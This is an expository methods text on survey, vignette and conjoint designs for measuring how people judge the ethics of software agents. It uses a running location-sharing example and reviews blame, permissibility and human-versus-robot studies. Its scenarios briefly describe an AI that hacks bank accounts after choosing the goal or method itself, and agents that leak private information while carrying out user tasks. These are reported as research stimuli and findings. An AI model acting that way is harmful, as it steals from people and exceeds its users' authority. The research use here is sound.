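# Survey and crowdsourcing methods for studying how people judge the ethics of software agents

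## What these studies ask and how they are built

Researchers who study how people judge the ethics of software agents show respondents what an agent did and ask whether it was acceptable, wrong, blameworthy or fair. A software agent is a program that chooses and carries out actions on someone's behalf, such as a phone app that shares its owner's location or a language model that reads a person's email and sends the replies. Respondents are often members of the public who are paid a small amount through a crowdsourcing platform, an online service that supplies many people for short tasks.

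These studies examine how people judge agents' conduct. A separate line of research examines how language models reason about moral questions, and it sometimes involves human participants too. In *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026), for instance, a language model produced 25,352 annotations of moral reasoning by language models, and human annotators served as a check on them. Those annotators assessed how a model reasons, not whether an agent behaved well. A model's reasoning and its behaviour can differ. *PrivacyAlign* (Tamber, Puri and colleagues, 2026), a study of how agents handle private information, cites an earlier benchmark that found a gap between the privacy norms models state and what the same models do when they carry out a user's instructions.

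The answers also don't settle what is right. Even if 80 percent of respondents (an invented figure) accept what an agent did, it may still have been wrong. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, call their approach "explanatory and descriptive rather than prescriptive or normative", and the same is true of most of this work. Privacy is a harder case. Tamber and colleagues argue that human judgement partly defines a privacy violation, because whether a disclosure wrongs someone depends on what people expect to happen to the information. That seems right, so a survey of expectations can provide some evidence about whether a disclosure was wrong. But the expectations of paid strangers may differ from those of the person whose information was disclosed, so the survey can't fully settle the question.

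### The running example and the basic terms

A phone assistant can share its user's location with everyone, with friends, with companions or with no one. If the user is with a companion, sharing the user's location also reveals the companion's, and the companion may object. This example is adapted from *Elessar* (Ajmeri, Guo and colleagues, 2020), a study in multiagent systems, the branch of computer science that deals with many interacting programs and the people they serve. Respondents in that study chose a sharing policy themselves, but in the version used here they read what the assistant did and judge it. The change matters because someone might choose "no one" for herself and still see nothing wrong with an assistant that shared her location with friends.

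One respondent might read: "A student is having dinner in a restaurant with a co-worker. The co-worker has asked her not to let people know where he is tonight. The student's phone assistant shares her location with all her friends." A short description like this is called a scenario, or a "vignette" in psychology. A scenario can also be a picture, a recording or a log of the agent's actions. Aguinis and Bradley (2014), in *Best Practice Recommendations for Designing and Implementing Experimental Vignette Methodology Studies*, adopt a definition in which a vignette represents "a systematic combination of characteristics". The characteristics that the researcher deliberately varies are called factors. Here the sharing policy is a factor with four levels and the companion's objection is one with two, which makes eight versions. Using three kinds of companion (co-worker, relative, friend) and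 eight places instead of one restaurant would raise the count to 192.

A construct is what a question is meant to measure. For example, "Was it acceptable for the assistant to do this?" is meant to measure permissibility, and "How much blame does the assistant deserve?" blame. The instrument is the full set of scenarios, questions and answer formats that a respondent sees.

Validity is the degree to which a measure captures what it is said to capture. If respondents take "acceptable" to mean "legal", or answer as though asked whether they would install the app, their answers have little validity as a measure of permissibility. Vignette researchers also use the word for two properties of a whole study. Internal validity is the confidence that the factor itself produced the difference in answers; a study loses it if, say, the companion objects only in scenarios set in a bar, never in those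 set in a library. External validity is the degree to which the result applies to people and situations outside the study.

Reliability is the degree to which a measure gives the same result when repeated. A respondent who rates the dinner 6 out of 7 and rates the identical text 2 a few minutes later has answered unreliably. For studies that collect many judgements from each person, Aguinis and Bradley recommend including four or five duplicate scenarios to detect such inconsistency. A reliable measure is not necessarily valid, because a person who misreads the question in the same way every time will answer consistently.

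### One version or all of them

In a between-subject design, each respondent sees one version of the scenario, and the researcher compares groups of people. In a within-subject design, each respondent sees every version, and the researcher compares answers from the same person. With eight versions of the dinner and a hypothetical 400 respondents, the first design yields 50 judgements per version and the second yields 400. The within-subject design also removes differences in temperament from the comparison, because a stern respondent judges all eight versions sternly.

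Differences between participants can be large. In one study reported in *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026), 153 participants considered an AI that checks whether people comply with moral standards, and 149 considered one that makes moral decisions. The average preference for the AI was 46.89 in the compliance group and 34.47 in the decision group, a gap of about 12 points. The standard deviations, which measure how widely individuals vary around their group's average, were 38.38 and 34.85, roughly three times the gap. The study still detected the effect, but this much variation means that a between-subject study needs more participants.

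In a within-subject design, someone who reads about the same dinner twice, once with an objection and once without, can see what the researcher is testing and may feel that the two answers ought to differ. Long runs of scenarios also tire people. Aguinis and Bradley stress a different weakness in the between-subject design, which is that a person who sees only one version has nothing to compare it with, so the answer may not reflect what that person really thinks. They advise researchers to supply plenty of shared background or to choose a within-subject or mixed design.

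Carro and Lagnado combined the two. In their scenario, an AI system hacks bank accounts to make money. One group read that the user had ordered the hacking, another that the user had asked only for money and the AI had picked the method, and a third that the AI had picked both the goal and the method. Every participant then rated both the user and the AI on separate 0–100 scales for causality, blame and foreseeability (how far each could have predicted the outcome).

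| Who chose what | Mean blame, AI | Mean blame, user |
|---|---|---|
| User chose goal and method | 47.4 | 86.7 |
| User chose goal, AI chose method | 73.7 | 49.7 |
| AI chose goal and method | 73.2 | 49.4 |

Comparisons across a row are within-subject, and comparisons down a column are between-subject. Nearly all the change in judgments occurs when the AI starts choosing the method, and letting it choose the goal as well adds very little. The location study could use the same design, with one group reading only about companions who object, another reading only about companions who do not, and everyone judging all four sharing policies.

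### Three uses of the answers

Researchers collect these judgements to describe public opinion, to score an agent's behaviour, or to set the preferences of simulated agents. A study that works well for one of these purposes can be nearly useless for another.

*Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI* (Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) surveyed opinion on 100 applications of AI. The US sample was representative in sex, age and political affiliation, and 589 people remained after exclusions. Each person rated 12 applications, drawn at random from one half of the list, on a scale from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable). Average ratings ranged from 1.31 for letting an AI make decisions about launching nuclear weapons to 6.01 for thanking an AI assistant. Many of the items describe what people do with AI or to it, so the study only partly covers the conduct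 of agents.

A survey of this kind covers many applications but examines each in little detail. Each application got a brief description and, on average, about 70 ratings. The survey could show that people like location sharing less than email drafting, but it could not easily show whether the companion's objection is the reason. Eriksson and colleagues did look for reasons, and found that five perceived qualities (risk, benefit, dishonesty, unnaturalness and reduced accountability) predicted 91.4 percent of the variation in average acceptability. But the same respondents supplied both the qualities and the ratings, and people may find fault with whatever they already reject. When the researchers gave equal weight to the perceptions of those who accepted an application and those who rejected it, the figure fell to 46.6 percent. An experiment on the dinner avoids this problem because the researcher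 decides whether the companion objects. *Mapping acceptance*, a methods paper on broad surveys, describes vignette studies as nearly the opposite of its own approach, because they take one case and test which of its features affect people's judgement.

Scoring an agent requires judgements of specific outputs. Tamber and colleagues had language models act as assistants in invented situations and write the final message or post. Annotators then read the situation and two candidate outputs, marked whether each leaked sensitive information and whether it left out something the task required, and said which they preferred. The dataset holds 3,516 annotations from 599 people on 1,350 pairs, or between two and three per pair on average. With so few people per pair, agreement between them matters a great deal. Two annotators gave the same answer about leaks 78.4 percent of the time and about omissions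 75.8 percent of the time. The agreement about omissions is little better than chance, because annotators marked only 16.5 percent of outputs as omitting anything, and two people answering at random at that rate would agree about 72 percent of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.558 for leaks and 0.120 for omissions. The annotators also did not see the record of what the agent had looked up, so they had little basis for deciding what was missing.

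The researchers kept a pair of outputs in this dataset only if three language models all judged that at least one of the two leaked. This is a sensible way to collect hard cases for scoring and training, but it means the proportion of leaks in the dataset can't be used to estimate how often agents leak in general. The dataset would also make a poor opinion survey.

Seeding a simulation requires complete survey data. *Infectious behaviour* (2026) simulates a crowd in which people may or may not follow instructions to wear a mask or keep their distance. A simulated person perceives a combination of conditions, for example an instruction that seems very effective and comes from a steward with whom the person strongly identifies. The program looks up the survey cell for that combination and draws from it the probability that the person complies, so it needs data for every combination that can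 arise. A simulation of the location assistant that used all the factors above would need answers for 192 cells, or a defensible way of estimating them. *From Survey Personas to LLM Agents* (2026) instead turns each survey respondent into one simulated agent, which starts from that person's own answer about a transport policy. This method requires a full profile of each respondent.

In both cases, averages are not enough. *An Adaptive, Data-Integrated Agent-Based Modeling Framework for Explainable and Contestable Policy Design* (2025) treats surveys as a source of distributions from which simulated agents get their varied starting attitudes. Suppose, as an invented example, that the average rating for sharing with friends is 4 out of 7. Everyone may have answered 4, or half may have answered 1 and half 7. An opinion report that gave only the average would look the same either way, but a simulated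 society would behave differently, because in the divided population the assistant runs into conflict whenever someone who answered 7 meets someone who answered 1.

### Two research traditions

Most of the techniques come from experimental moral psychology, where researchers hold a scenario steady, change one element and compare the answers. *Micro-narratives* describes such vignettes as stable stimuli that share a common structure while the elements of theoretical interest vary. Psychologists usually report a difference between conditions. The best-known related work on machines is probably the Moral Machine, a website that asked visitors whom a self-driving car should spare.

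Multiagent systems researchers need people's value preferences in a form that agents can use to choose actions. *New Foundations of Ethical Multiagent Systems* (Murukannaiah, Ajmeri and colleagues, 2020) calls for agents that represent the preferences of their own user and of the other people they affect, either as rankings or as numbers. An assistant that weighs the user's pleasure in being found by friends against the companion's privacy has to put the two on one scale. This is usually done with a utility, a number for how good an outcome is for a person. *Guiding Sociotechnical Systems toward Value-Norm Equilibrium* (Ajmeri, De Vos and colleagues, 2026) also calls for measurement, with indices of how well people's values fit the norms that govern them and simulations that estimate when a poor fit leads to change.

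An error that is harmless in one tradition can be serious in the other. Suppose a friendly wording raises every acceptability rating by one point (again invented). The difference between the dinner with an objection and the dinner without one stays the same, so the psychologist's result still holds. But a simulated assistant that shares whenever the rating exceeds 4 will now share more often. Some multiagent researchers doubt that surveys can supply the numbers a simulation needs at all. Murukannaiah and colleagues write that asking people directly which values they prefer is "likely to be futile", citing evidence that answers to hypothetical moral questions do not predict behaviour. They would rather have agents learn from what people do. Yet three of the four also wrote *Elessar*, which appeared at the same conference and used a survey to seed its simulation. Perhaps a survey gives a simulation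 a better start than guesswork, though it does not record how people actually behave.

### The order of work

A study starts from its intended use, which determines the construct. The researchers then write the scenarios, fix the factors and their levels, and word the questions and answer formats. Next they decide whom to ask and how many people they need, recruit them, and remove careless or automated answers. They analyse the judgements and, if the conclusions depend on it, test whether the same people give the same answers later and whether those answers match what people do. If they want a simulation, they then convert the answers into probabilities or utilities. Aguinis and Bradley divide a vignette study into ten decisions, six of which belong to planning. Statistical analysis can do little to correct a bad choice at that stage. If the companion objects in every scenario, for example,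 researchers cannot tell from the answers how much the objection mattered.

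## Choosing the judgement to measure

Researchers need to decide which judgement to measure before they write any scenarios, because a fact that changes one judgement may not change another. For example, a student's software assistant might share her location with all her friends, although her co-worker had asked her not to let people know where he was. A respondent may think this was wrong but blame nobody, or find it acceptable but still want a different assistant.

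### Six judgements

| Judgement | Model question | A case in which it parts from another |
|---|---|---|
| Permissibility | Was it acceptable for the assistant to share her location with her friends? | Acceptable in general, wrong as done: the student allows such sharing, but the assistant shares only when its maker earns money from it |
| Wrongness | Was what the assistant did morally wrong? | Wrong but not blameworthy: the co-worker objected in a note that the assistant had no access to |
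| Blame | How much blame does the assistant deserve? | Blamed but still trusted: one careless disclosure after a faultless year |
| Fairness | Did the assistant treat the co-worker fairly? | Acceptable each time, unfair overall: it gives way when relatives object and never when co-workers do |
| Trust | Would you rely on this assistant to handle your location? | Not blamed but not trusted: a network fault keeps sending the location to the wrong people |
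| Preference | Would you rather have this assistant or one that asks before it shares? | Permitted but not preferred: people accept the sharing and still choose the assistant that asks |

In their experiments comparing people's judgements of robots and humans, Scheutz and Malle ask separately whether a possible action is permissible, whether the action the agent took was morally wrong, and how much blame the agent deserves for it. Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz (2021) explain in *Blaming the Reluctant Robot* that the difference matters because people can judge what is permitted before anyone has acted. To assign blame, people also consider whether the agent acted intentionally, whether it could have prevented the outcome and what its reasons were.

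Their procedure would work for the dinner. The story stops when the assistant has to decide whether to share, and respondents say whether sharing is permissible. They then learn that the assistant did share, and rate how much blame it deserves. Someone who has just called sharing impermissible may feel obliged to blame the assistant, so a cautious researcher would ask each question to a different group.

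Respondents answer questions about wrongness, permissibility and blame differently. PsyPost's *New scientific findings highlight the complexity of moral judgments of AI agents* describes an experiment with a trolley dilemma, in which a runaway vehicle will kill several people unless someone diverts it towards one. Participants rated the act as equally wrong whether a human or an AI did it, but they found it less permissible for the AI and blamed the AI more. If the researchers had asked only about wrongness, they would have found no difference between judgements of the human and the AI.

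Fairness is harder to measure with a single scenario, because it usually involves a comparison between people. Respondents who read about one co-worker at one dinner can't know whether the assistant would have treated a relative the same way, and many will probably answer as if they had been asked whether the action was permissible. A fairness study should therefore show respondents how the assistant treats at least two people.

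Trust and preference depend on how competent people think the agent is, as well as on how it behaved. Blame has a different complication, because researchers sometimes use it to measure whether people see a machine as a moral agent. *A systematic review of moral agency in artificial agents* (Tok, Powell and Guellaï, 2026), which drew on 36 studies, lists blame among the indirect signs of this, since a direct measure is recent and few studies have used it. A high blame rating is reasonable evidence that people see the machine as a moral agent, but a low one is ambiguous, because the respondent may think that machines can't be blamed or that this machine did nothing wrong.

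### Whom the judgement is about

At least four parties could be to blame for the dinner: the assistant, the student who uses it, the developer who programmed its sharing rule, and the company that offers it to the public. The developer and the company may be different organisations. For example, a company might license an assistant that asks before sharing, then turn that step off to attract more users.

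If the survey asks only about the assistant, people who hold someone else responsible have no good way to answer. Some will enter zero, and others may enter the blame they would give the developer. Komatsu and colleagues looked for such people by asking respondents to explain their ratings. In their second experiment, 25.1 percent of the US respondents and 18.7 percent of the Japanese respondents who read about a robot either rejected it as a target of moral judgement or shifted the blame to its designers.

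Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame?*, found that the more people blamed one agent, the less they blamed the other, whether the agents were humans or machines. People who see an AI as human-like also blame it more and the humans involved less, according to Scimex's *We're more likely to blame AI for moral misdeeds*. Giving the assistant a friendly name and voice could therefore lower the blame that falls on the company, and a study with a single blame question would miss this.

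Asking respondents to rate each party separately is safer than asking them to divide a fixed amount of blame. In the bank-hacking experiment by Carro and Lagnado, the mean ratings for user and AI added up to about 134 when the user chose the method and about 123 when the AI did. Respondents did not treat blame as a fixed total, and making them divide one would have hidden this difference. *Exploring Responsibility Attribution in Realistic Scenarios Involving Intelligent Agents* likewise measures blame for the platform separately from blame for the adviser it provides.

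### One's own view and the view one expects of others

Researchers can ask for the respondent's own view ("Is it OK for the assistant to share her location?") or for a perceived norm ("How many people in your area would say it is OK?"). The respondent's own view is the right measure for a report on public opinion, but simulating people who fear disapproval also requires the perceived norm, even if it is mistaken.

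*Data Privacy and Pluralistic Ignorance* (Rader, 2023) put both questions to 746 US adults with no background in technology. Of the 240 people asked about phones that track location, 72 percent said it was OK for people to allow this, but on average they estimated that 50 percent of residents in their area would agree. The gap was wider for harmless uses: 98 percent approved of using a phone as an alarm clock and 96 percent of using one as a cookbook, while the average estimates were 68.6 and 61.5 percent.

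Pluralistic ignorance means that people privately dislike a practice but go along with it because they think everyone else approves. Rader concludes that her results are consistent with this. She cites respondents' high general concern about privacy (4.3 out of 5) and their reluctance to allow tracking after reading that a phone could detect how often they visit the restroom. But respondents approved more than they thought their neighbours did, which is the opposite of what pluralistic ignorance would predict. Their estimates of their neighbours' approval may also be partly guesses. They answered in steps of ten, and the median for location was exactly 50, which many people might enter if they had no idea.

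The study's experiment shows more clearly why the two questions need separating. Each respondent read that most or few residents used their phones in a certain way, and that most or few approved of it. When both were "most", respondents thought "somebody like you" would be more likely to use the phone that way, by about 1.4 points on a scale from 0 to 10 in the alarm-clock scenario, but they didn't say they were more willing to do it themselves. Rader treats the answer about "somebody like you" as a measure of what respondents themselves would do, reasoning that people are more candid about others. That may be so, but the answer may equally be a prediction about other people, and the study can't show which it is.

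Acceptance can also depend on who would be exposed to the agent. In a master's thesis, *Ethical Design and Acceptability of Artificial Social Agents*, Vythilingam (2021) asked people about software agents in roles that humans usually fill, and found that they accepted the agents more readily for society in general than for someone close to them. Both answers are the respondent's own view, but a survey that asks only about "people" may overstate how readily respondents would accept an agent for a sister or a partner.

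### The same act by a human and by a machine

Researchers have asked for over a decade whether people judge machines by different standards. In *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?*, Malle, Scheutz and colleagues (2015) reported what they describe as the first comparison of moral judgements about humans and robots. Their two online experiments, with 316 people in total, used a trolley dilemma set in a mine. Respondents had a stronger expectation that the robot should sacrifice one person for the good of many than that the human should, and they blamed the robot more than the human for refraining.

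The result for blame has replicated better than the result for permissibility. Komatsu and colleagues reanalysed the first of the two experiments and found that 73.5 percent thought the sacrifice permissible for the robot and 65.4 percent for the human, a gap that could easily be chance among 127 people. They also report that later US replications found no such gap. In three more studies, described in *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?*, Malle and Scheutz again found that people blamed robots more for doing nothing than for acting, and blamed humans more for acting.

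Komatsu and colleagues then ran the comparison in Japan and the United States. In their second experiment, a repairman or a repair robot can save four miners by opening a chute, but doing so kills one worker. Each respondent read about one agent and one decision, and rated blame on a slider from no blame to the most blame possible. The analysis covered 712 people in Japan and 422 in the United States.

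| Measure | Robot | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Intervening is permissible, US | 54.8% | 56.8% |
| Intervening is permissible, Japan | 50.6% | 39.7% |
| Mean blame for intervening, both countries | 42.4 | 41.2 |
| Mean blame for not intervening, both countries | 23.7 | 14.3 |

People blamed the robot more only when it failed to intervene. In the US sample alone, this difference was not statistically significant, though earlier US studies had found it. The comparison between countries is weak because the Japanese respondents were students, averaging 21 years old, and the Americans were crowdsourcing workers, averaging 37.

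A less obvious problem is that the researchers excluded from the analysis everyone who rejected the robot as a target of judgement. This removed 151 of the 703 people who had read about a robot but nobody who had read about a human, so the two groups were no longer strictly comparable. Those 151 people would probably have given the robot little blame, in which case including them would have narrowed the gap.

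Americans blame the robot more even though they judge the same things permissible for both agents. Komatsu and colleagues suggest that this is because people find it easier to imagine, and so excuse, a human's reluctance to kill. Alternatively, the permissibility question may have been too coarse. Someone can think that both agents may open the chute but only the robot *must*, and a yes-or-no question about permissibility would not detect this difference.

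Later work does not show a general tendency to judge machines more harshly. In the studies by Meier and colleagues, blame depended on whether the agent had broken a norm, and was no greater for machines than for humans. Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles of human and AI and found that when one party set the goal and the other carried it out, people put more blame on the one who carried it out. The AI's role therefore seems to explain most of the heavy blame it received in the bank-hacking story. The review *How AI Reshapes Human Morality* nevertheless states that people tend to blame AI more than humans when it causes harm. In research on direct interaction, however, people attribute less responsibility to an artificial partner than to a human one. These findings may all be right, since the person judging is an outside observer in some studies and takes part in the interaction in others.

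The content of the dilemma also matters. *Innocence over utilitarianism* reports eight experiments with 3,752 people in which doing nothing was not an option. People judged a robot's decision to rescue one innocent accident victim more favourably than a decision to rescue two people who had caused the accident, and a web survey of about 19,000 people showed the same pattern. So people do not simply want robots to save the greatest number. Very little of this evidence concerns everyday matters such as location sharing, and I would not assume that results from life-and-death dilemmas apply to them.

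### Checking rules and making decisions

Most of these experiments ask about an agent that makes a hard choice. Many agents only apply rules that someone else has set, as the assistant would under a company policy of never sharing when a companion objects. *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* reports that people evaluate an AI more favourably than a human in that role. In its first experiment, 259 people read about a shoe company in which either an AI or an executive checked that manufacturing was ethical. Their intention to buy averaged 4.88 out of 7 with the AI and 4.53 with the executive. In a third experiment, about a bank, the gap was larger (5.24 against 4.21), and people suspected the AI less of ulterior motives.

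An intention to buy shoes is an indirect measure of people's opinion of the agent inspecting the factory. The human in the comparison was also an executive, and respondents read that the company had a financial reason to cut corners, so they may have been rejecting a conflict of interest rather than a human inspector. A fourth experiment tried to test the role of motives by telling some respondents that the agent had put profit before ethics in the past. The researchers expected this to remove the AI's advantage, but buying intentions fell by about 1.35 points for both agents and the AI's small lead stayed the same. Respondents still suspected the human more, so the result is weak evidence about whether motives explain the AI's advantage.

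The fifth experiment found a gap of about 12 points between checking compliance and making moral decisions, on a scale where 100 meant that an AI would produce more ethical outcomes than a human. The compliance group's average was only about one standard error below the midpoint, so that group had no clear preference, whereas the decision group clearly preferred the human. The experiment shows that people mind an AI checking compliance less than they mind one making moral decisions, but it does not show that they would rather have an AI than a human check compliance.

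### When a study needs a human control group

In a human control group, participants read the same scenario with a person in the agent's place. A study needs this group if it draws a conclusion about machines in particular, for example that people hold software assistants to a stricter standard than human secretaries. Without it, a high blame rating for the assistant might reflect what people think of anyone who ignores a companion's objection. Designers who want to borrow rules from a human profession also need the comparison, to learn whether people expect a machine to follow them.

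Researchers don't need the control group if they only want to know which of the assistant's policies people accept, or which of two outputs is better. These studies compare versions of the agent's conduct, and it is usually better to assign respondents to those versions. A simulation that contains only software agents doesn't need human controls either, but one in which both people and assistants share locations does.

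The human in the comparison has to be a fair match. For the dinner, this could be a personal secretary who manages the student's phone, has heard the same objection and gains nothing by sharing. Even then, readers bring assumptions about what a person and a machine can think and feel, and these can affect the comparison. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2026) tested such assumptions in four preregistered experiments with 2,702 people, describing an AI as autonomous, sentient (able to feel), both or neither. Describing the AI as sentient did more to increase how much mind people attributed to it and their moral concern for AI, while describing it as autonomous did more to increase their sense that AI is a threat. The phrase "the assistant decided by itself" is therefore not neutral, and a study that uses it should also use it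 for the secretary.

### Where a list of values comes from

Some studies also ask respondents which values are at stake, either to explain people's judgements or to give an agent preferences to act on. These studies need a list of values to offer respondents.

One source is a general theory, such as the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's refined theory of 19 values, which are arranged in a circle so that neighbouring values express similar motives. A standard questionnaire measures how much each value matters to a person. Vythilingam used it alongside five principles of AI ethics (beneficence, non-maleficence, autonomy, justice and explicability) and built models to test whether people's values could predict which principles they put first. Researchers can use the existing questionnaire and compare their respondents with other samples, but the values are broad. Privacy, the most obvious concern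 at the dinner, is not one of the 19, so a researcher would have to look for it under personal security or freedom of action.

The alternative is to build the list from what people say about one context. Liscio and colleagues proposed a method for this in *Axies* (2021). It starts with a collection of written opinions on the topic. Software selects opinions that differ from those already read, so annotators see a wide range without reading everything. Each annotator lists the values that seem to lie behind the opinions, with keywords for each value, and the annotators then merge their lists. The researchers tried the method on Covid-19 measures and sustainable energy, and found that the resulting values were specific to the context and that ordinary people could understand them.

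For location sharing, such a list might include "being easy to find in an emergency" and "not having to explain where I was" (both invented). Respondents can apply these directly to the dinner. But the list depends on whose opinions went into it, and it can't easily be compared with a list for email. Schwartz's values are better for describing what kind of people the respondents are, but I think the context-specific list is worth the extra work if the aim is to explain or simulate decisions about location.

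### How the wrong choice shows in the data

Respondents' written reasons are often the quickest way to check which question they answered. If people who rated permissibility explain that they "would never install this", they were answering a question about use. In the second experiment by Komatsu and colleagues, about 18 percent of respondents who read about a robot rejected it as a target of moral judgement when they explained their blame ratings, but under 5 percent did so when they explained their answers about permissibility. When many blame ratings are zero, researchers can use the reasons to distinguish people who excuse the assistant from people who think no machine can be blamed, a difference the average rating doesn't show.

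Researchers can also add a fact to a scenario that should affect one judgement more than another. For example, if the assistant had no way of knowing about the objection, ratings of blame should fall sharply and ratings of wrongness much less. If blame ratings hardly change, respondents are probably rating how bad the outcome was. If two questions get almost identical answers in every scenario, respondents may be reading both as "Do you like this?"

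A value list fails in its own way: respondents keep choosing "other", or describe concerns that match nothing on offer.

General attitudes to AI can also affect answers more than the judgement a study is meant to measure. In the experiment that compared compliance with moral decisions, respondents' prior attitude to AI correlated with their answers at 0.41, which corresponds to about 17 percent of the variation. The difference between the two roles, which the study was designed to measure, accounted for less than 3 percent. The effect of the role was still real, because respondents were randomly assigned to the versions. But anyone who used those answers to rank individual respondents by their views on compliance would mostly be ranking them by how much they like AI.

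## Writing the scenarios

Researchers usually build the scenarios as a factorial survey. They list the features of a situation that might matter, combine them in every possible way, and randomly assign the resulting scenarios to respondents. Random assignment makes it unlikely that a difference in ratings between, say, scenarios involving relatives and those involving co-workers comes from who happened to read each version.

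### Crossing the factors

For the location assistant, the factors could be the companion (a co-worker, a relative or a friend), the place (a restaurant or a clinic) and the sharing policy (everyone, friends, the companion only, or no one). The levels of a factor should differ in ways that could change the judgement. Ajmeri and colleagues chose eight places that differed in safety or sensitivity. A library and an airport were safe, a night hike and a hurricane were unsafe, a drug rehabilitation centre and a bar visited with a fake ID were sensitive, and a graduation and a conference were not sensitive.

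Crossing the three factors gives 3 × 2 × 4 = 24 scenarios. One of them reads: "A student is at a clinic with a relative, who has asked her not to let people know where he is. The student's phone assistant shares her location with all her friends." The other 23 use the same sentences with a different companion, place or policy.

The companion's request appears in all 24 scenarios, so this design can't show how much the request matters. Making it a factor would double the number of scenarios to 48. Leaving it out would be worse, because some respondents would assume that a co-worker minds more than a friend does, and the measured effect of "co-worker" would include those imagined objections. Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues (2019), in *Conjoint Survey Experiments*, call this problem "masking".

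The researcher then removes combinations that can't occur. Ajmeri and colleagues also asked about users who were alone. Adding "alone" as a fourth level here would give 32 scenarios, and in two of them the assistant would share the location with a companion when the user has none. Without those two, the companion-only policy never appears with a user who is alone, so the researcher can compare all four policies only in scenarios with a companion. Combinations that are merely unusual should stay. A student can run into a co-worker at a clinic, and deleting those cases would make it harder to separate the effect of the place from that of the companion.

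### Dividing the scenarios among respondents

Twenty-four near-identical texts are tedious to read, so each respondent gets a set of eight. The obvious division would give one group all the co-workers, another all the relatives and a third all the friends. But any difference between companions would then also be a difference between groups of people. This division is better:

| Place and policy | Set A | Set B | Set C |
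|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant, everyone | co-worker | relative | friend |
| Restaurant, friends | relative | friend | co-worker |
| Restaurant, companion only | friend | co-worker | relative |
| Restaurant, no one | co-worker | relative | friend |
| Clinic, everyone | relative | friend | co-worker |
| Clinic, friends | friend | co-worker | relative |
| Clinic, companion only | co-worker | relative | friend |
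| Clinic, no one | relative | friend | co-worker |

Every respondent now sees each policy once in each place, and all three companions, but only some of the combinations of policy, place and companion. If relatives seem to matter more at the clinic than at the restaurant, part of that effect may therefore come from differences between the groups who read the three sets.

A computer could instead draw eight scenarios at random for each person. *Experimental Vignette Studies in Survey Research* argues against this, because random drawing leaves it to chance which effects get mixed up, and the researcher has to assume that the factors don't interact (for example, that the companion makes the same difference in both places). With planned sets, the researcher decides which effects get mixed up and can sacrifice the least interesting ones. Planning is clearly worth the trouble for 24 scenarios.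 It takes more skill with thousands, and Treischl and Wolbring (2022), in *The Past, Present and Future of Factorial Survey Experiments*, found that researchers use up-to-date statistics more often than sophisticated methods of drawing scenarios.

The last factor is the actor, either a software assistant or a human one. Each respondent sees only one, because someone who saw both do the same thing would probably guess the purpose of the study. Three sets and two actors make six groups. With 600 respondents (an invented figure), each group has 100 people, and each of the 48 versions gets 100 judgements.

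*Designing Valid and Reliable Vignette Experiments for Survey Research* (Steiner, Atzmüller and Su, 2016) includes a between-subject factor in its study of what Austrians consider a fair income gap between men and women. It also discusses blocking by respondent strata, which means assigning the vignette sets separately within groups, such as women and men, so that no set goes mainly to one group.

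### Conjoint experiments

In a conjoint experiment, respondents usually see two options side by side in a table and choose between them. Bansak and colleagues illustrate the method with a survey of 503 American crowdsourcing workers, who each saw 15 pairs of invented Democratic presidential candidates. The candidates varied in ten attributes, from age to climate policy. For each pair, respondents rated both candidates from 1 to 7 and said which they preferred.

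Those attributes allow 362,880 different candidates, and the respondents together saw at most 15,090 of them. The researchers could still estimate each attribute's effect, because each of its levels appeared with many random combinations of the other attributes. The usual estimate is the average marginal component effect (AMCE), the average change in the chance that people choose an option when one attribute changes.

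A conjoint version of the location study would describe two assistants in a table. The place and the companion would go above the table, since both assistants face the same situation, and the rows would list who each assistant shares with, whether it asks first and whether it tells the companion afterwards. Choices show which assistant people prefer, but a person may find both unacceptable and still pick one, so it is worth asking for ratings as well.

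Too few attributes lead to masking, and too many may lead respondents to give the first answer that seems good enough. Bansak and colleagues conclude that online workers can probably handle more than ten. They also made some levels more common than others so that the candidates would resemble the politicians who were likely to run. For example, a candidate was four times as likely to be straight as gay. A location study could make restaurants more common than clinics for the same reason, although researchers could then learn little about clinics from its average results.

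### Several scenarios for each condition

Suppose a companion's request lowers the acceptability of sharing by 2 points at a dinner, 1 point on a train and 0.3 points at a football match. A researcher who used only the dinner would report an effect of 2 points. Recruiting ten thousand more people would make that figure more precise but would not show that the effect is smaller in other settings.

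A study therefore needs several scenarios for each condition to support conclusions beyond the specific texts it used. The 24 scenarios above include only one clinic and one restaurant, so they can support a claim about those two places but not about sensitive places in general. A general claim would need other sensitive places, such as a courthouse and a support group, each with an ordinary place for comparison. Ajmeri and colleagues had two places of each kind, which is still too few to show how much places of the same kind differ. Several of the comparisons of robots and humans described earlier used the same dilemma in a mine, so their results may partly reflect something peculiar to that story.

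The additional scenarios should also change one thing at a time where possible. Rader's experiment had 12 conditions based on three uses of a phone, each with a different privacy risk. For example, an alarm clock could reveal oversleeping, and a digital cookbook could reveal the user's health. Including three uses makes her findings on social influence more general. But if people are less willing to allow location tracking than to use the cookbook, the design can't show whether the reason is the use or the risk.

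### The Moral Machine

The largest experiment of this kind concerns self-driving cars. For *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) built a website that showed visitors a car whose brakes had failed. The car would kill one group if it stayed on course and another if it swerved. Visitors answered the question "What should the self-driving car do?" by clicking on one of the two outcomes.

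The researchers varied nine factors:

- humans or pets
- more or fewer characters
- young or old
- women or men
- fit or less fit
- higher or lower social status
- pedestrians crossing legally or illegally
- pedestrians or passengers
- staying on course or swerving

The website presented dilemmas in sessions of 13. One dilemma was entirely random, and two focused on each of the first six factors in the list. The computer drew the other three factors at random each time. Each group had one to five characters, chosen from 20 types, which allowed about 26 million dilemmas.

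Between June 2016 and December 2017, about 2.3 million people from 233 countries, dependencies and territories made 39.61 million decisions. They most strongly preferred to spare humans over pets, more characters over fewer, and the young over the old. The chance of being spared was 0.49 higher for young characters than for old ones, so people choosing between the two spared the young about three times in four. They had weaker preferences for sparing women, fit people and people of high status.

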